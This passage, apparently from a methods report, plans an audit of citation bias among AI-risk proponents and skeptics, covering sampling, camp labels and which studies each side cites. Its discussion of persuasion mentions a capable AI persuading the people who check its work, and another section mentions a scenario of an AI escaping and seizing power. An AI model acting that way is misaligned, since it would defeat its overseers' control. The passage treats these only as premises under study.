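| Favorable | 31 (52%) | 29 (48%) |
| Any other stance | 20 (30%) | 47 (70%) |

Nearly half of the authors favorable to the original finding mentioned a large contradictory replication without giving a reason to discount it, so a count of objections would miss them. The second row shows that authors who were not favorable sometimes presented a defense of the finding too, so a coder can't infer an author's stance from an objection and has to record the two separately.

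Hardwicke and colleagues sorted 58 counterarguments into three groups. In 45, the author said that the replication differed from the original in an important way or that the effect appears only under certain conditions. Another 11 cited other studies that had found the effect, and two questioned the replicators' skill. Few authors were defending their own work. Of the 45 articles with counterarguments, three had an author from one of the original teams and nine had a past collaborator of an original first author, although the search by surname may have missed some.

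Citation counts may understate how many people changed their minds. A psychologist who accepts that ego depletion failed to replicate has little reason to write about it again, so the remaining citations come disproportionately from people who still believe in the effect. Hardwicke and colleagues acknowledge this, and they followed the citations for only three to five years. Their figures are better evidence of what authors wrote after a failed replication than of what psychologists as a group believed.

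### Critiques cited as support

Some authors cite a critique as if it supported the idea it attacks, a case of what Greenberg called citation diversion. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) looked for this in 613 articles that cite any of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the claim that people change their behavior when they know someone is observing them. The citing authors affirmed the effect in 468 articles (76%), were neutral in 105, and rejected it in only 40.

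| Critique | Articles classed | Affirm the effect | Cite the critique as support | Reject the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul (1978) | 277 | 197 | 189 | 17 |
| Jones (1992) | 140 | 103 | 60 | 18 |
| Wickström and Bendix (2000) | 196 | 168 | 155 | 5 |

The two authors classified the articles separately and then compared their classifications. They treated any case they couldn't agree on as neutral and didn't report how often they agreed. They also set a low bar for counting a critique as cited in support of the Hawthorne effect. Most such citations appear where an author explains how a study tried to avoid the effect, which implies that the effect is real but doesn't state that the critique confirms it.

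This rule probably exaggerates the misreading of two of the critiques. Franke and Kaul reanalyzed the factory data without testing for the Hawthorne effect and dismissed it only in passing. Wickström and Bendix argued that the term is too vague and covers several ways that taking part in a study can change the outcome, so someone who cites them for the idea that participation changes behavior isn't entirely wrong. Jones is the clearest case. He looked for the effect in the factory data and found little or no evidence of it, yet 60 of 140 articles cited him as support for it and only 18 agreed with him.

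Letrud and Hernes suspect that many authors who cited the critique hadn't read or understood it. They also note that readers who accepted it would probably drop the Hawthorne effect from their own papers, so they wouldn't show up in the citations. Citing a critique doesn't prove that an author acknowledged the criticism, so coders need to know what the cited work found.

Many authors never cite the critique. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) describes a study by Jeannette Banobi and colleagues of seven fisheries papers and 24 rebuttals of them. The papers had received 2,982 citations from other authors, while the rebuttals had received only 323 citations. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On* (2011), all seven papers had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. Rebuttals in less prominent journals would probably be cited less even if nobody were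 avoiding them, so the gap alone is not evidence of bias.

Authors may also ignore a rebuttal because it concerns a claim they aren't using. Branch (2013) examined 664 papers that cited a 2006 article on marine biodiversity, notorious for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Only 11% of them referred to that projection, while 40% cited the article for what it said about biodiversity and the benefits that ecosystems provide. An auditor who expected a caveat about the 2048 projection in every citing paper would have wrongly counted hundreds of omissions. The coder therefore has to record which claim an author takes from a study before deciding which objections apply.

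### Policy statements on media effects

Malte Elson, Christopher Ferguson and colleagues (2019) audited public statements, which resemble AI-risk essays more closely than journal articles do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Policy Statements on the Effects of Media Overlook Scientific Complexity*, they collected 24 statements by professional organizations, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, on how media violence, sexual content and screen time affect people. They divided the statements by topic among subgroups of the team, who rated them using a common checklist.

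The team judged that 19 of the 24 statements showed citation bias by leaving out existing evidence against their conclusion. They also judged that 22 made the research look more consistent than it was, 19 exaggerated the effects, and 15 applied findings far beyond the settings studied. Only one statement mentioned that scholars in the field disagree. In an AI-risk audit, the 19 cases of citation bias would count as selection problems, and the 15 overgeneralizations as failures to caution that a welcome result may not hold in other settings.

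These judgments depend heavily on what the raters think the evidence shows. A rater who considers the evidence of harm solid would see less false consistency in a statement that calls it solid. The raters were media researchers who had their own views on media effects and didn't all agree. One of them, Ferguson, is a prominent critic of claims that media violence causes real violence. CBLDF, a group that defends comic books against censorship, reports that he accused the American Academy of Pediatrics of cherry-picking research in a statement on "virtual violence." His opinion doesn't make the ratings wrong, but ratings from researchers who disagree with him would help show how much the results depend on the rater.

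An organization may also cite a narrow set of studies without meaning to favor one answer. The World Happiness Report (2026) points out that scientific organizations represent different disciplines and may reach very different conclusions on the same question because they emphasize different methods. A pediatricians' group, for example, might rely on clinical studies and overlook psychology experiments.

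### The missing comparison

The table compares the four main audits.

| Audit | Unit coded | Categories | Blinding | Agreement | Main number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatsioni and colleagues | Article citing a contradicted claim | Favorable, equivocal, unfavorable | None reported | Weighted kappa 0.91 (two independent coders) | 50% still favorable to vitamin E in 2005 |
| Hardwicke and colleagues | Article citing a study that failed to replicate | The same three, plus unclassifiable; counterarguments coded separately | None reported | Second coder's check changed 5% of classifications | 52% of favorable authors who cited the replication gave a counterargument |
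| Letrud and Hernes | Article citing a critique | Affirmative, neutral, negative; whether cited as support | None reported | No figure; unresolved cases became neutral | 76% affirmed the effect |
| Elson and colleagues, as described by the Association for Psychological Science | Policy statement | Checklist of faults, including citation bias and overgeneralization | None mentioned in the news release | No figure in the news release | 19 of 24 showed citation bias |

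The first two are less independent than they look. John Ioannidis is an author of both, and they share their main categories.

A more serious limitation for an AI-risk audit is that each study follows either one claim at a time or documents that mostly lean one way. The studies show how authors handle results they dislike, but not whether the same authors would have raised the same objections to results they like. Hardwicke and colleagues found that 52% of the favorable authors who cited an unwelcome replication argued against it. If those authors would also have argued against 52% of welcome replications, the odds ratio for treatment would be 1, because they would be equally critical of both. If they would have argued against only 10% (a hypothetical figure), the odds ratio would be nearly 10.

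An auditor could make such a comparison using the vitamin E literature. Four years before HOPE, a trial called CHAOS, with 2,002 patients, found that vitamin E cut cardiovascular events by 47%. The auditor could take articles that cite both trials and count the objections to each trial. Objections about the patients' diets or the length of the trial could apply to either one, so an author who raised them only against HOPE would be applying a double standard unless the trials differed in those respects.

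One of the counterarguments that Tatsioni and colleagues list comes close to such a case. CHAOS also produced data on deaths, which showed no benefit. A defender of vitamin E objected that these data came from a research letter that wasn't peer reviewed and included data from after the trial had officially ended. Raising this objection only against the deaths data looks partisan, but it may not have applied to the trial's favorable result, which came from the main publication. A coder needs to check such details before calling two results equally open to an objection.

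The psychology project that tested flag and money priming repeated 13 original studies, but Hardwicke and colleagues followed only those two. If the project confirmed some of the others, an auditor could check whether authors who welcomed a confirmation were as quick to say that the replication differed from the original as authors who faced a contradiction. Because the same laboratories ran all the replications, differences in replication quality would explain less of any gap between the two groups.

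The comparison also requires coders to notice caveats that authors left out. CBS News reported that Canadian researchers looked for such omissions in citations of a one-paragraph 1980 letter about addiction to opioid painkillers. Authors had cited the letter more than 600 times, mostly as evidence that addiction was rare, and most did not mention that it concerned only hospitalized patients. Doctors later prescribed opioids to people at home with bad backs or arthritis, whom the letter did not cover. The researchers could count this omission because they knew what the letter covered before they read the articles that cited it.

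## Sampling documents and assigning authors to camps

An audit of the AI-risk debate has to begin with the documents, because it examines what each camp's authors cite and what they leave out. Most of the audits described so far instead began with a study or a claim and collected the documents that cited it.

### Which documents count

The population might be every English-language document from 2014 to 2026 with at least 1,000 words of argument about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. That would include papers, books, think-tank reports, magazine essays, forum posts and written testimony to legislatures. It should also include documents that cite no social science, because they are evidence of what their camps leave out.

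The auditor then needs a sampling frame, a list from which to draw the sample. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, had no list of AI researchers to survey, so they took 43,325 articles from four computer-science categories of a preprint archive, extracted the names of 165,226 authors and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. This method applies one rule to everybody, but it would suit an audit poorly because most of those authors have probably never written about catastrophe, and the archive contains no magazine essays. An audit needs a separate list for each genre, such as a scholarly catalogue for papers, a forum's archive for posts and a legislature's records for testimony.

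The same sampling rule has to apply to both camps within each genre. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety (*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, 2026). For ethics, they took the complete proceedings of two conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection. They found that 1.48% of the ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright, compared with 0.34% of the safety papers. The difference may be real, but part of it could come from the sampling, because conferences that invite social criticism publish different material from technical laboratories.

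Search terms can favor a camp too. A search for "existential risk" will find most proponents but may miss a skeptic who writes only about "doomers" or "hype", so the auditor should take terms from both camps' writing. The auditor can test the search by checking how many already known documents it finds. The reference list of *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* would be a useful source of known documents, because it includes essays from *Noema* and *MIT Technology Review* as well as journal articles. If the search misses many of the skeptical items, the auditor should widen the terms and search again rather than add the missing items by hand, which would fill the sample with well-known essays.

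The same text may appear as a forum post, a preprint and a journal article. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints partly to avoid counting such work twice. An AI-risk audit has to include some preprints, but it can avoid double counting by keeping one version of each text, chosen by a fixed rule such as the earliest complete one.

### Genre, year and prolific authors

Journal reviewers often ask authors to state the limits of the studies they cite, while magazine editors often cut such remarks for length. If one camp mainly writes papers and the other mainly writes essays, this difference between genres will look like a difference between camps. For example, if authors in both camps attached a caveat to 40% of the studies they cite in papers and 10% of those they cite in essays, the camp that mainly writes papers would appear to add caveats more often.

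| Citing passages with a caveat | Proponents | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| In papers | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| In essays | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| **In both genres together** | **34 of 100 (34%)** | **16 of 100 (16%)** |

The odds ratio is 1 within each genre, but the combined figures give 2.7, which makes proponents look much more careful. With equal numbers of passages from papers and essays, both camps would have a rate of 25%.

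Genre can also distort a comparison within one camp. If skeptics mentioned welcome results mostly in essays and discussed unwelcome ones mostly in papers, the unwelcome results would get more caveats even if every author treated both kinds of result alike.

The auditor therefore stratifies the sample, dividing the population into cells by genre, period and camp and drawing from each cell separately. Because the auditor doesn't know the camps at the start, they can draw a large first sample by genre and period, read just enough of each document to assign a camp, and then draw the final sample from the labeled documents. With six genres, three periods and two camps there are 36 cells, so drawing ten documents from each would give a sample of 360.

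Some cells will be nearly empty, especially those for skeptical journal papers. If only eight such papers exist for a period, the auditor should take all eight and accept that the comparison in that cell will be imprecise. The auditor can't fill the gap with essays, because that would bring back the problem in the table. Cells of equal size also don't reflect what people read, so to describe the debate as a whole, the auditor has to weight each cell by its share of the population.

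The year matters because authors can't cite replications that don't exist yet, and the balance between the camps changes over time. In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analyzed podcast interviews from 2018 to 2026 and found that the odds of a pessimistic conclusion about AI were about 1.5 times as high after the release of ChatGPT as before it. That figure covers all AI topics, not just existential risk. If written documents show the same shift, an unstratified sample would contain more recent proponents than recent skeptics, and the proponents would have had more failed replications to mention.

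A few people write a large share of the forum posts, so the auditor should also cap the number of documents per author. Suppose one author wrote 40 of a camp's 100 sampled posts and objects to 80% of the unwelcome results in them, while everyone else objects to 20%. If each post cites one unwelcome result, the camp's rate is 44%. With a cap of three posts per author, chosen at random, the rate falls to 23%, much closer to the other authors' 20%. Passages by the same author still aren't independent of each other, so the later analysis has to account for that.

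### Labels that don't depend on citations

Auditors must assign authors to camps by their stated positions or survey answers, never by what they cite. If an auditor labeled authors as skeptics because they mostly cite experiments in which people supervised machines well, the auditor would then find that skeptics prefer such experiments, but only because they had been selected that way.

The table compares three ways of dividing up the debate that don't use citations.

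| Source | What receives a label | Labels | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Papers and their authors, by keyword | 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers, 609 mixed | Tests of which papers to include |
| *Why They Disagree* | Spoken conclusions, by language models | On existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic, 16 neutral | Test of how well the models extracted arguments |
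| Field | Survey answers | Two clusters of correlated beliefs among 111 experts | None needed, since people reported their own views |

#### Keyword scores

Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and applied them to 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. A paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by its total matches, so a paper with only safety terms scores 1 and one with only ethics terms scores 0. They classed papers with scores in between as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

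Anyone can easily repeat this procedure, but it measures a paper's topic, not its author's position. "Existential risk", "power-seeking" and "self-preservation" are all on the safety list. A paper arguing that machines will never seek power could score 1, the same as a paper warning that they will.

The keywords also matched many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers, the false positive rate was 41.3% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model remove irrelevant papers, and two people checked 120 of its decisions. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but this seems to be their raw agreement rate, since 111 of 120 is 92.5%. The check covered only whether a paper belonged in the collection, and the keywords still determined its score.

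Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, so their result does not depend on citations, but a milder circularity remains. A paper counts toward the score of each of its co-authors, which pushes their labels toward agreement. This effect accounts for some of the 83.1% of collaborations that stay within one field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the links. Both changes break the connection between a shared paper and a shared label, so neither comparison can show how much of the 83.1% comes from that connection.

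#### Coded conclusions

Koçak and colleagues came closer to measuring positions. Two language models labeled each conclusion in the podcast interviews as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic about a given topic, and a third made the final decision. The label depends on the topic. For example, the roboticist Sergey Levine said that current risks come more from human misuse and unreliable systems than from systems that are too capable. The models labeled this conclusion as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the reliability of AI systems.

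Two doctoral students checked whether the models had represented the speakers' reasoning faithfully in 200 extracted arguments, and accepted 196 without reservation. Koçak and colleagues report no human check of the optimistic and pessimistic labels, which are the part an audit would need.

The label "optimistic" also covers speakers who may not be skeptics. Some optimistic speakers expect no superintelligence soon, while others expect powerful systems but think engineers will add safeguards along the way. The second group may accept that AI would be dangerous without those safeguards, so the auditor has to decide in advance whether calling the risk "serious but manageable" counts as skepticism.

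The models received each conclusion with its supporting premises. In a citation audit, those premises would include the cited social science studies, and a coder who read them might infer an author's camp from the evidence. The auditor should therefore remove references and descriptions of studies before anyone assigns a camp.

#### Surveys

Asking authors directly avoids having to interpret their prose. But Field found two clusters of beliefs, not of people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further than his data when it describes them as two polarized camps among experts. He linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and with correlations that weak, many people could hold some beliefs from each cluster.

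Field collected no personal information, so nobody can match his respondents to the documents they wrote. An auditor could survey the sampled authors, but at Field's response rate of about 10%, only about 30 of 300 authors would answer, perhaps mostly those with the strongest interest in the subject. An author's answer in 2026 may also differ from the views they expressed in a 2018 essay.

#### A workable rule

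Coding stated positions is the best main method, because it works for every document that states one. A survey can then check the labels of authors who reply. Coders could read the title, introduction and conclusion with the citations removed, copy the sentence that states the position, and answer one fixed question, such as whether the author thinks advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe this century. These coders shouldn't later code the citing passages, because they will know which camp each document belongs to.

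The auditor could adapt the possible answers from four codes that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model apply to 163 papers: the paper endorses a risk, qualifies it, contests it, or describes it without taking a position. Authors who endorse the risk would count as proponents, those who contest it as skeptics, and the rest as neither. The "contests" code needs narrowing, though, because it includes papers that call a risk misframed as well as those that call it overstated, and someone can object to how a risk is framed without thinking it unlikely.

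Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's check of another set of labels shows how uncertain such coding can be. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. When they scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest (kappa 0.48 and 0.38). They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The first figures better indicate how often two independent readers would agree, so an audit should report agreement on its camp labels as measured before any such changes.

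People's statements about the risk can also differ from their conduct. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given estimates of roughly 10 to 25% for an AI catastrophe while their companies continue to build AI. They are proponents by their statements, but someone who judged by conduct might call them skeptics. The audit should use the statements, because people may have many reasons to build a technology they fear, such as expecting a rival to build it anyway. It can record each person's employer separately.

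### People who fit neither camp

Many people who work on AI belong to neither camp. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The other 97% can't all be counted as skeptics, since a person can worry more about misinformation and still take extinction seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits. People who write about catastrophe probably have firmer views than these researchers, but some will fall between the two camps.

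Critics who stress present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, are the hardest group to place. Many of them argue that attention to extinction diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already hurting. This argument is about priorities and could be right even if the chance of extinction were high. An author who makes only this argument hasn't expressed doubt about the risk, so the auditor shouldn't class that author as a skeptic.

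*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) provides a precedent for a third group. It divides the debate by risk assessment into proponents of existential risk, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. It examines only one founding text for each group, which is enough to describe the positions but not to estimate how common a practice is within a group.

How an auditor classifies critics of present harms can change the audit's result. Suppose the audit includes experiments showing that people rely too heavily on machines. These are unwelcome to a skeptic who argues that people can supervise AI, but the critics welcome them as evidence that today's systems are already doing damage. If the auditor counts the critics as skeptics, their approval of these experiments will look like a willingness to accept unwelcome evidence. The numbers below are invented, and the third row applies the skeptics' definitions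 of welcome and unwelcome to the critics.

| Group | Objections to welcome results | Objections to unwelcome results | Odds ratio for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponents | 25 of 100 | 30 of 60 | 3.0 |
| Skeptics without the critics | 12 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 6.0 |
| Critics of present harms | 16 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 0.17 |
| Skeptics with the critics | 28 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.1 |

When the critics form their own group, the skeptics have an asymmetry of 6 and the proponents 3. When the auditor counts the critics as skeptics, that camp's asymmetry falls to 1.1, so it looks almost perfectly even-handed and only the proponents appear to have a double standard, even though the documents are the same. The critics and the original skeptics each object mostly to evidence against their own position, but because those positions differ, their asymmetries cancel out in the combined figure.

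Adding the critics to the proponents instead would raise the proponents' odds ratio from 3.0 to about 3.5, so this choice would matter much less here. The auditor should keep the critics as a separate group in the main analysis and also report the result of adding them to each camp. The grouping should be settled before any citing passages are coded, because an auditor who has seen the results could choose the one that makes one camp look better.

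### Authors who change their minds

A single label for a person's whole career would misclassify anyone who has switched camps. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues studied interviews by pairing every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one. They had to discard 40 of 9,222 pairs because both conclusions came from the same person. Some of these people may have changed their minds between episodes, while others may have been hopeful about one danger and fearful about another.

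The auditor should label each document by the position it states. If a document doesn't state one, the auditor can use the author's nearest clear statement made within a year or so of the document, unless the author is known to have changed position in between. Documents with no usable statement go into the unassigned group, as do those whose co-authors say they disagree about the risk.

Authors who switched camps are also worth studying separately. If someone cited the same experiment before and after switching, the auditor can check whether they began objecting to it when its result became unwelcome. Comparing the same person at two dates removes stable differences in expertise and writing style. The author may have had a good reason for the new objection, such as a replication that failed in the meantime, so the auditor has to check what evidence was available at each date.

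## Listing the imported studies and deciding whom each one helps

After labeling the documents by camp, the auditor needs a list of the social science results that they cite or could have cited. The auditor can either collect every study cited in the sampled documents or choose a set of relevant studies in advance. Only the second method reliably reveals omissions.

Suppose researchers have published 20 equally sound experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes. People did well in ten of them, which skeptics welcome, and badly in the other ten. The skeptics in the sample cite eight of the experiments in which people did well and none of the others, while the proponents write about different topics and cite none of the 20. If the auditor collected the list from these documents, it would contain only those eight experiments, and skeptics would seem to have left nothing out. With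 a fixed list of all 20, the auditor would see that skeptics cited 80% of the welcome results and none of the unwelcome ones.

The collected list is still useful for measuring treatment asymmetry and for checking the fixed list. If many authors cite a study that isn't on the fixed list, that list is probably too narrow.

### Fixing the list in advance

The auditor first writes down the premises that social science could test, such as "people can tell when an adviser is misleading them" or "rival companies can keep an agreement." Specialists who don't write about AI risk then search their own field's reviews and handbooks for studies that bear on each premise. Each camp can also nominate the same number of studies, so that neither can complain that the list ignores its best evidence. Another team would still produce a somewhat different list, as the salt reviewers did, so it is worth having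 two teams work separately and reporting whether the audit's result depends on the list used.

The auditor should count an opportunity to cite a study only when the document discusses the premise that the study tests and, as in the bisphenol A audit, the study was already public. An essay on economic growth, for example, may have no reason to mention research on political canvassing, and then the omission shouldn't count against it. With 60 documents and 40 studies, there are 2,400 possible pairs. If each document discusses one of four topics and each topic has ten studies, only 600 of those pairs are opportunities, and excluding pairs in which the study appeared too late reduces the number further.

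Each entry on the list should be a single finding, because one publication can contain results that help different camps. If the entries were whole papers, an author who cited only the results that help their own camp would get credit for citing the others too.

The auditor should also separate social science about AI from studies of other subjects. Anyone who cites an experiment on campaign visits as evidence about AI has to argue that the findings carry over from human campaigners to machines. Findings from a chatbot experiment require less of that argument, but they go out of date as models improve. If skeptics mostly cited older research on people and proponents mostly cited new research on chatbots, an auditor who pooled the studies could mistake a difference between the two kinds of research for a difference between the camps.

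### Persuasion

Some arguments for AI risk assume that a capable system could persuade people to help it, such as those who are supposed to check its work. Research on election campaigns suggests that changing minds is hard. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on how campaign contact and advertising affect Americans' choice of candidate, and found an average effect of zero in general elections. They then ran nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

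Kalla and Broockman found two rare exceptions. Campaigns changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Campaigns also had an effect when they contacted people long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, but it faded. The gains from finding the right voters can be large. In one state, using early experiments to choose whom to contact yielded 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls and intuition, according to *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017).

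Conversations with AI have produced larger effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence tailored to their beliefs. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. A proponent could cite this as evidence that AI can change even stubborn beliefs, and a skeptic as evidence that AI helps people reason better.

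The newest large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

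In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations on policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. These findings need separate entries because proponents would welcome AI's lead over experts, while skeptics would welcome the decay. Each entry also needs its own date, since the paper first appeared in June 2026 and an author who cited it in July could not have mentioned the follow-up.

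AI kept its lead over different kinds of human persuader across the experiments, but the same team ran them all, with online participants who had chosen to take part, so they are weaker evidence of replication than 49 field experiments. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Kalla and Broockman studied votes in real campaigns, while Hackenburg and colleagues mostly studied opinions on policy after a paid conversation. The effects of early campaigning also faded, which resembles the decay in the newer study.

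For a comparison that doesn't involve AI, the auditor could pair the zero average with field experiments in which canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite these experiments too. Both findings concern human persuaders, so an objection that people differ from machines would apply equally to each.

The auditor then has to check how authors use these findings. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, quote Kalla and Broockman's abstract to support their view that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. The quotation stops just before the sentence that introduces the two exceptions. Simon and Altay's skepticism about election effects doesn't by itself make them skeptics about catastrophe. The same goes for *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, which predicts that durably changing public opinion at scale will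 remain difficult. An auditor therefore can't count either text as a skeptic's on this evidence alone.

The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* is a clearer example from a proponent. It replies to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The essay counters with a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than humans in one-on-one debates when it could personalize its arguments. The experiment is relevant, but winning a debate is different from persuading someone to act against their own self-interest.

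Hackenburg and colleagues came somewhat closer in their fourth experiment, which let participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, people who talked to AI gave 14.7 pence more than those who talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm. This was real money, but a small sacrifice for a good cause. The same research can therefore be strong evidence that AI changes opinions and weak evidence that it can manipulate people.

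### Economic growth

Some proponents expect AI to do research that speeds up further progress, including progress in AI. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers historical support for this kind of feedback. Kremer proposed that more people produce more ideas, and that better technology then allows the population to grow. In his data from one million B.C. to 1990, annual population growth was about 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, the number of researchers might again grow along with technology.

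Nobody can replicate human history, but other economists can reanalyze Kremer's data or replace them with better estimates. His estimates for the distant past are largely guesswork, and the pattern broke down after world population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. A critic can raise either point, and readers can check it.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), is the paper usually cited on the other side. They estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also find that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years. Research productivity fell in farming and medicine too, which makes the result less likely to be peculiar to computer chips, though it still depends on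 how one measures an idea.

François Chollet (2017) made this kind of argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, saying that science advances at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing effort. The figures from Bloom and colleagues would help his case. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also accepts that ideas get harder to find, but he describes models in which growth accelerates because AI could add research effort faster than the problems get harder. An auditor who assumed that the finding helps only skeptics would misread Davidson.

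### Cooperation between rivals

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. *Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) applies related reasoning to AI. It models a single race in which developers may skimp on safety to win.

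The result can change if the players expect to meet again. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p*, and each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *p* is 1/2 or more.

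Unlike a theorem, experiments on how people play these games have a replication record. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled laboratory results and found that people cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue. But people don't always cooperate when the theory allows it.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. She studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation systems for generations without ruining them, and drew eight principles from the successful cases, such as monitoring users and starting with mild penalties. Michael Cox and colleagues later reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported, though they suggested rewording some of them. It is less clear how much these findings tell us about AI companies,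 which can hide what they are training more easily than villagers can hide their use of a shared pasture.

Ostrom's work can help proponents as well as skeptics, even though the one-shot game seems a more natural fit for proponents. People who worry about AI also have a use for evidence that rivals can cooperate. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield fear that competition will lead companies to neglect safety, and they look for conditions that would help companies cooperate, such as trust and shared benefits. Ostrom's findings weaken the claim that a reckless race is inevitable but strengthen the claim that an agreement is worth attempting, and a proponent could make both claims in the same essay.

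### Human judgment

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) draws on research about errors in reasoning, including scope neglect, in which people's concern barely rises with the number of lives at stake. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people react similarly to human deaths, they may not grasp how much worse extinction is than an ordinary disaster.

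The bird study exaggerates how common scope neglect is. Richard Carson's 1997 review found that most surveys testing for it detected some sensitivity to scale. Because the finding has a mixed record, either camp could reasonably object to it.

Yudkowsky also discusses the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described a woman, Linda, who had been active in political causes as a student. In one version, 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The error is easy to reproduce with similar wording, but it becomes much rarer when researchers ask how many of 100 such women fit each description.

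Yudkowsky uses the conjunction fallacy to warn that extra detail can make a prediction feel more plausible while making it less probable. A skeptic can apply the same warning to a detailed story in which an AI escapes, copies itself and seizes power. The fallacy could therefore be useful to both camps, for different purposes.

Both sides can also cite research on forecasting. Philip Tetlock (2005), in *Expert Political Judgment*, followed predictions by 284 experts for about two decades and found that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Skeptics can use this result to dismiss confident predictions of catastrophe, and proponents can use it to dismiss confident reassurance. Later tournaments confirmed that forecasting is hard but also identified "superforecasters", who were consistently more accurate than others. Most tournament questions had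 answers within about a year, so the superforecasters' record is much weaker evidence for the accuracy of their estimates for 2100.

*AI is not normal technology* cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that language models have passed the median public forecaster. That finding belongs with social science about AI because it concerns how well machines predict events. A skeptic who cites Tetlock on human experts but not this finding hasn't necessarily left out relevant evidence.

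### Rating direction

The same result can support opposite arguments, so the auditor shouldn't decide alone which side each study helps. Equal numbers of raters from both camps should read a neutral summary of each finding and say whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely, assuming it is correct and also applies to advanced AI. The summary should say who took part, what the researchers did and what happened, and leave out the authors' interpretation.

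The closest precedent is *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (Reinero, Wills and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether psychologists, most of whom are liberal, had let weak studies through when the results suited liberals. The team collected 194 articles reporting studies that other researchers had tried to replicate. It included scientists with different expectations about the answer and registered its analysis in advance.

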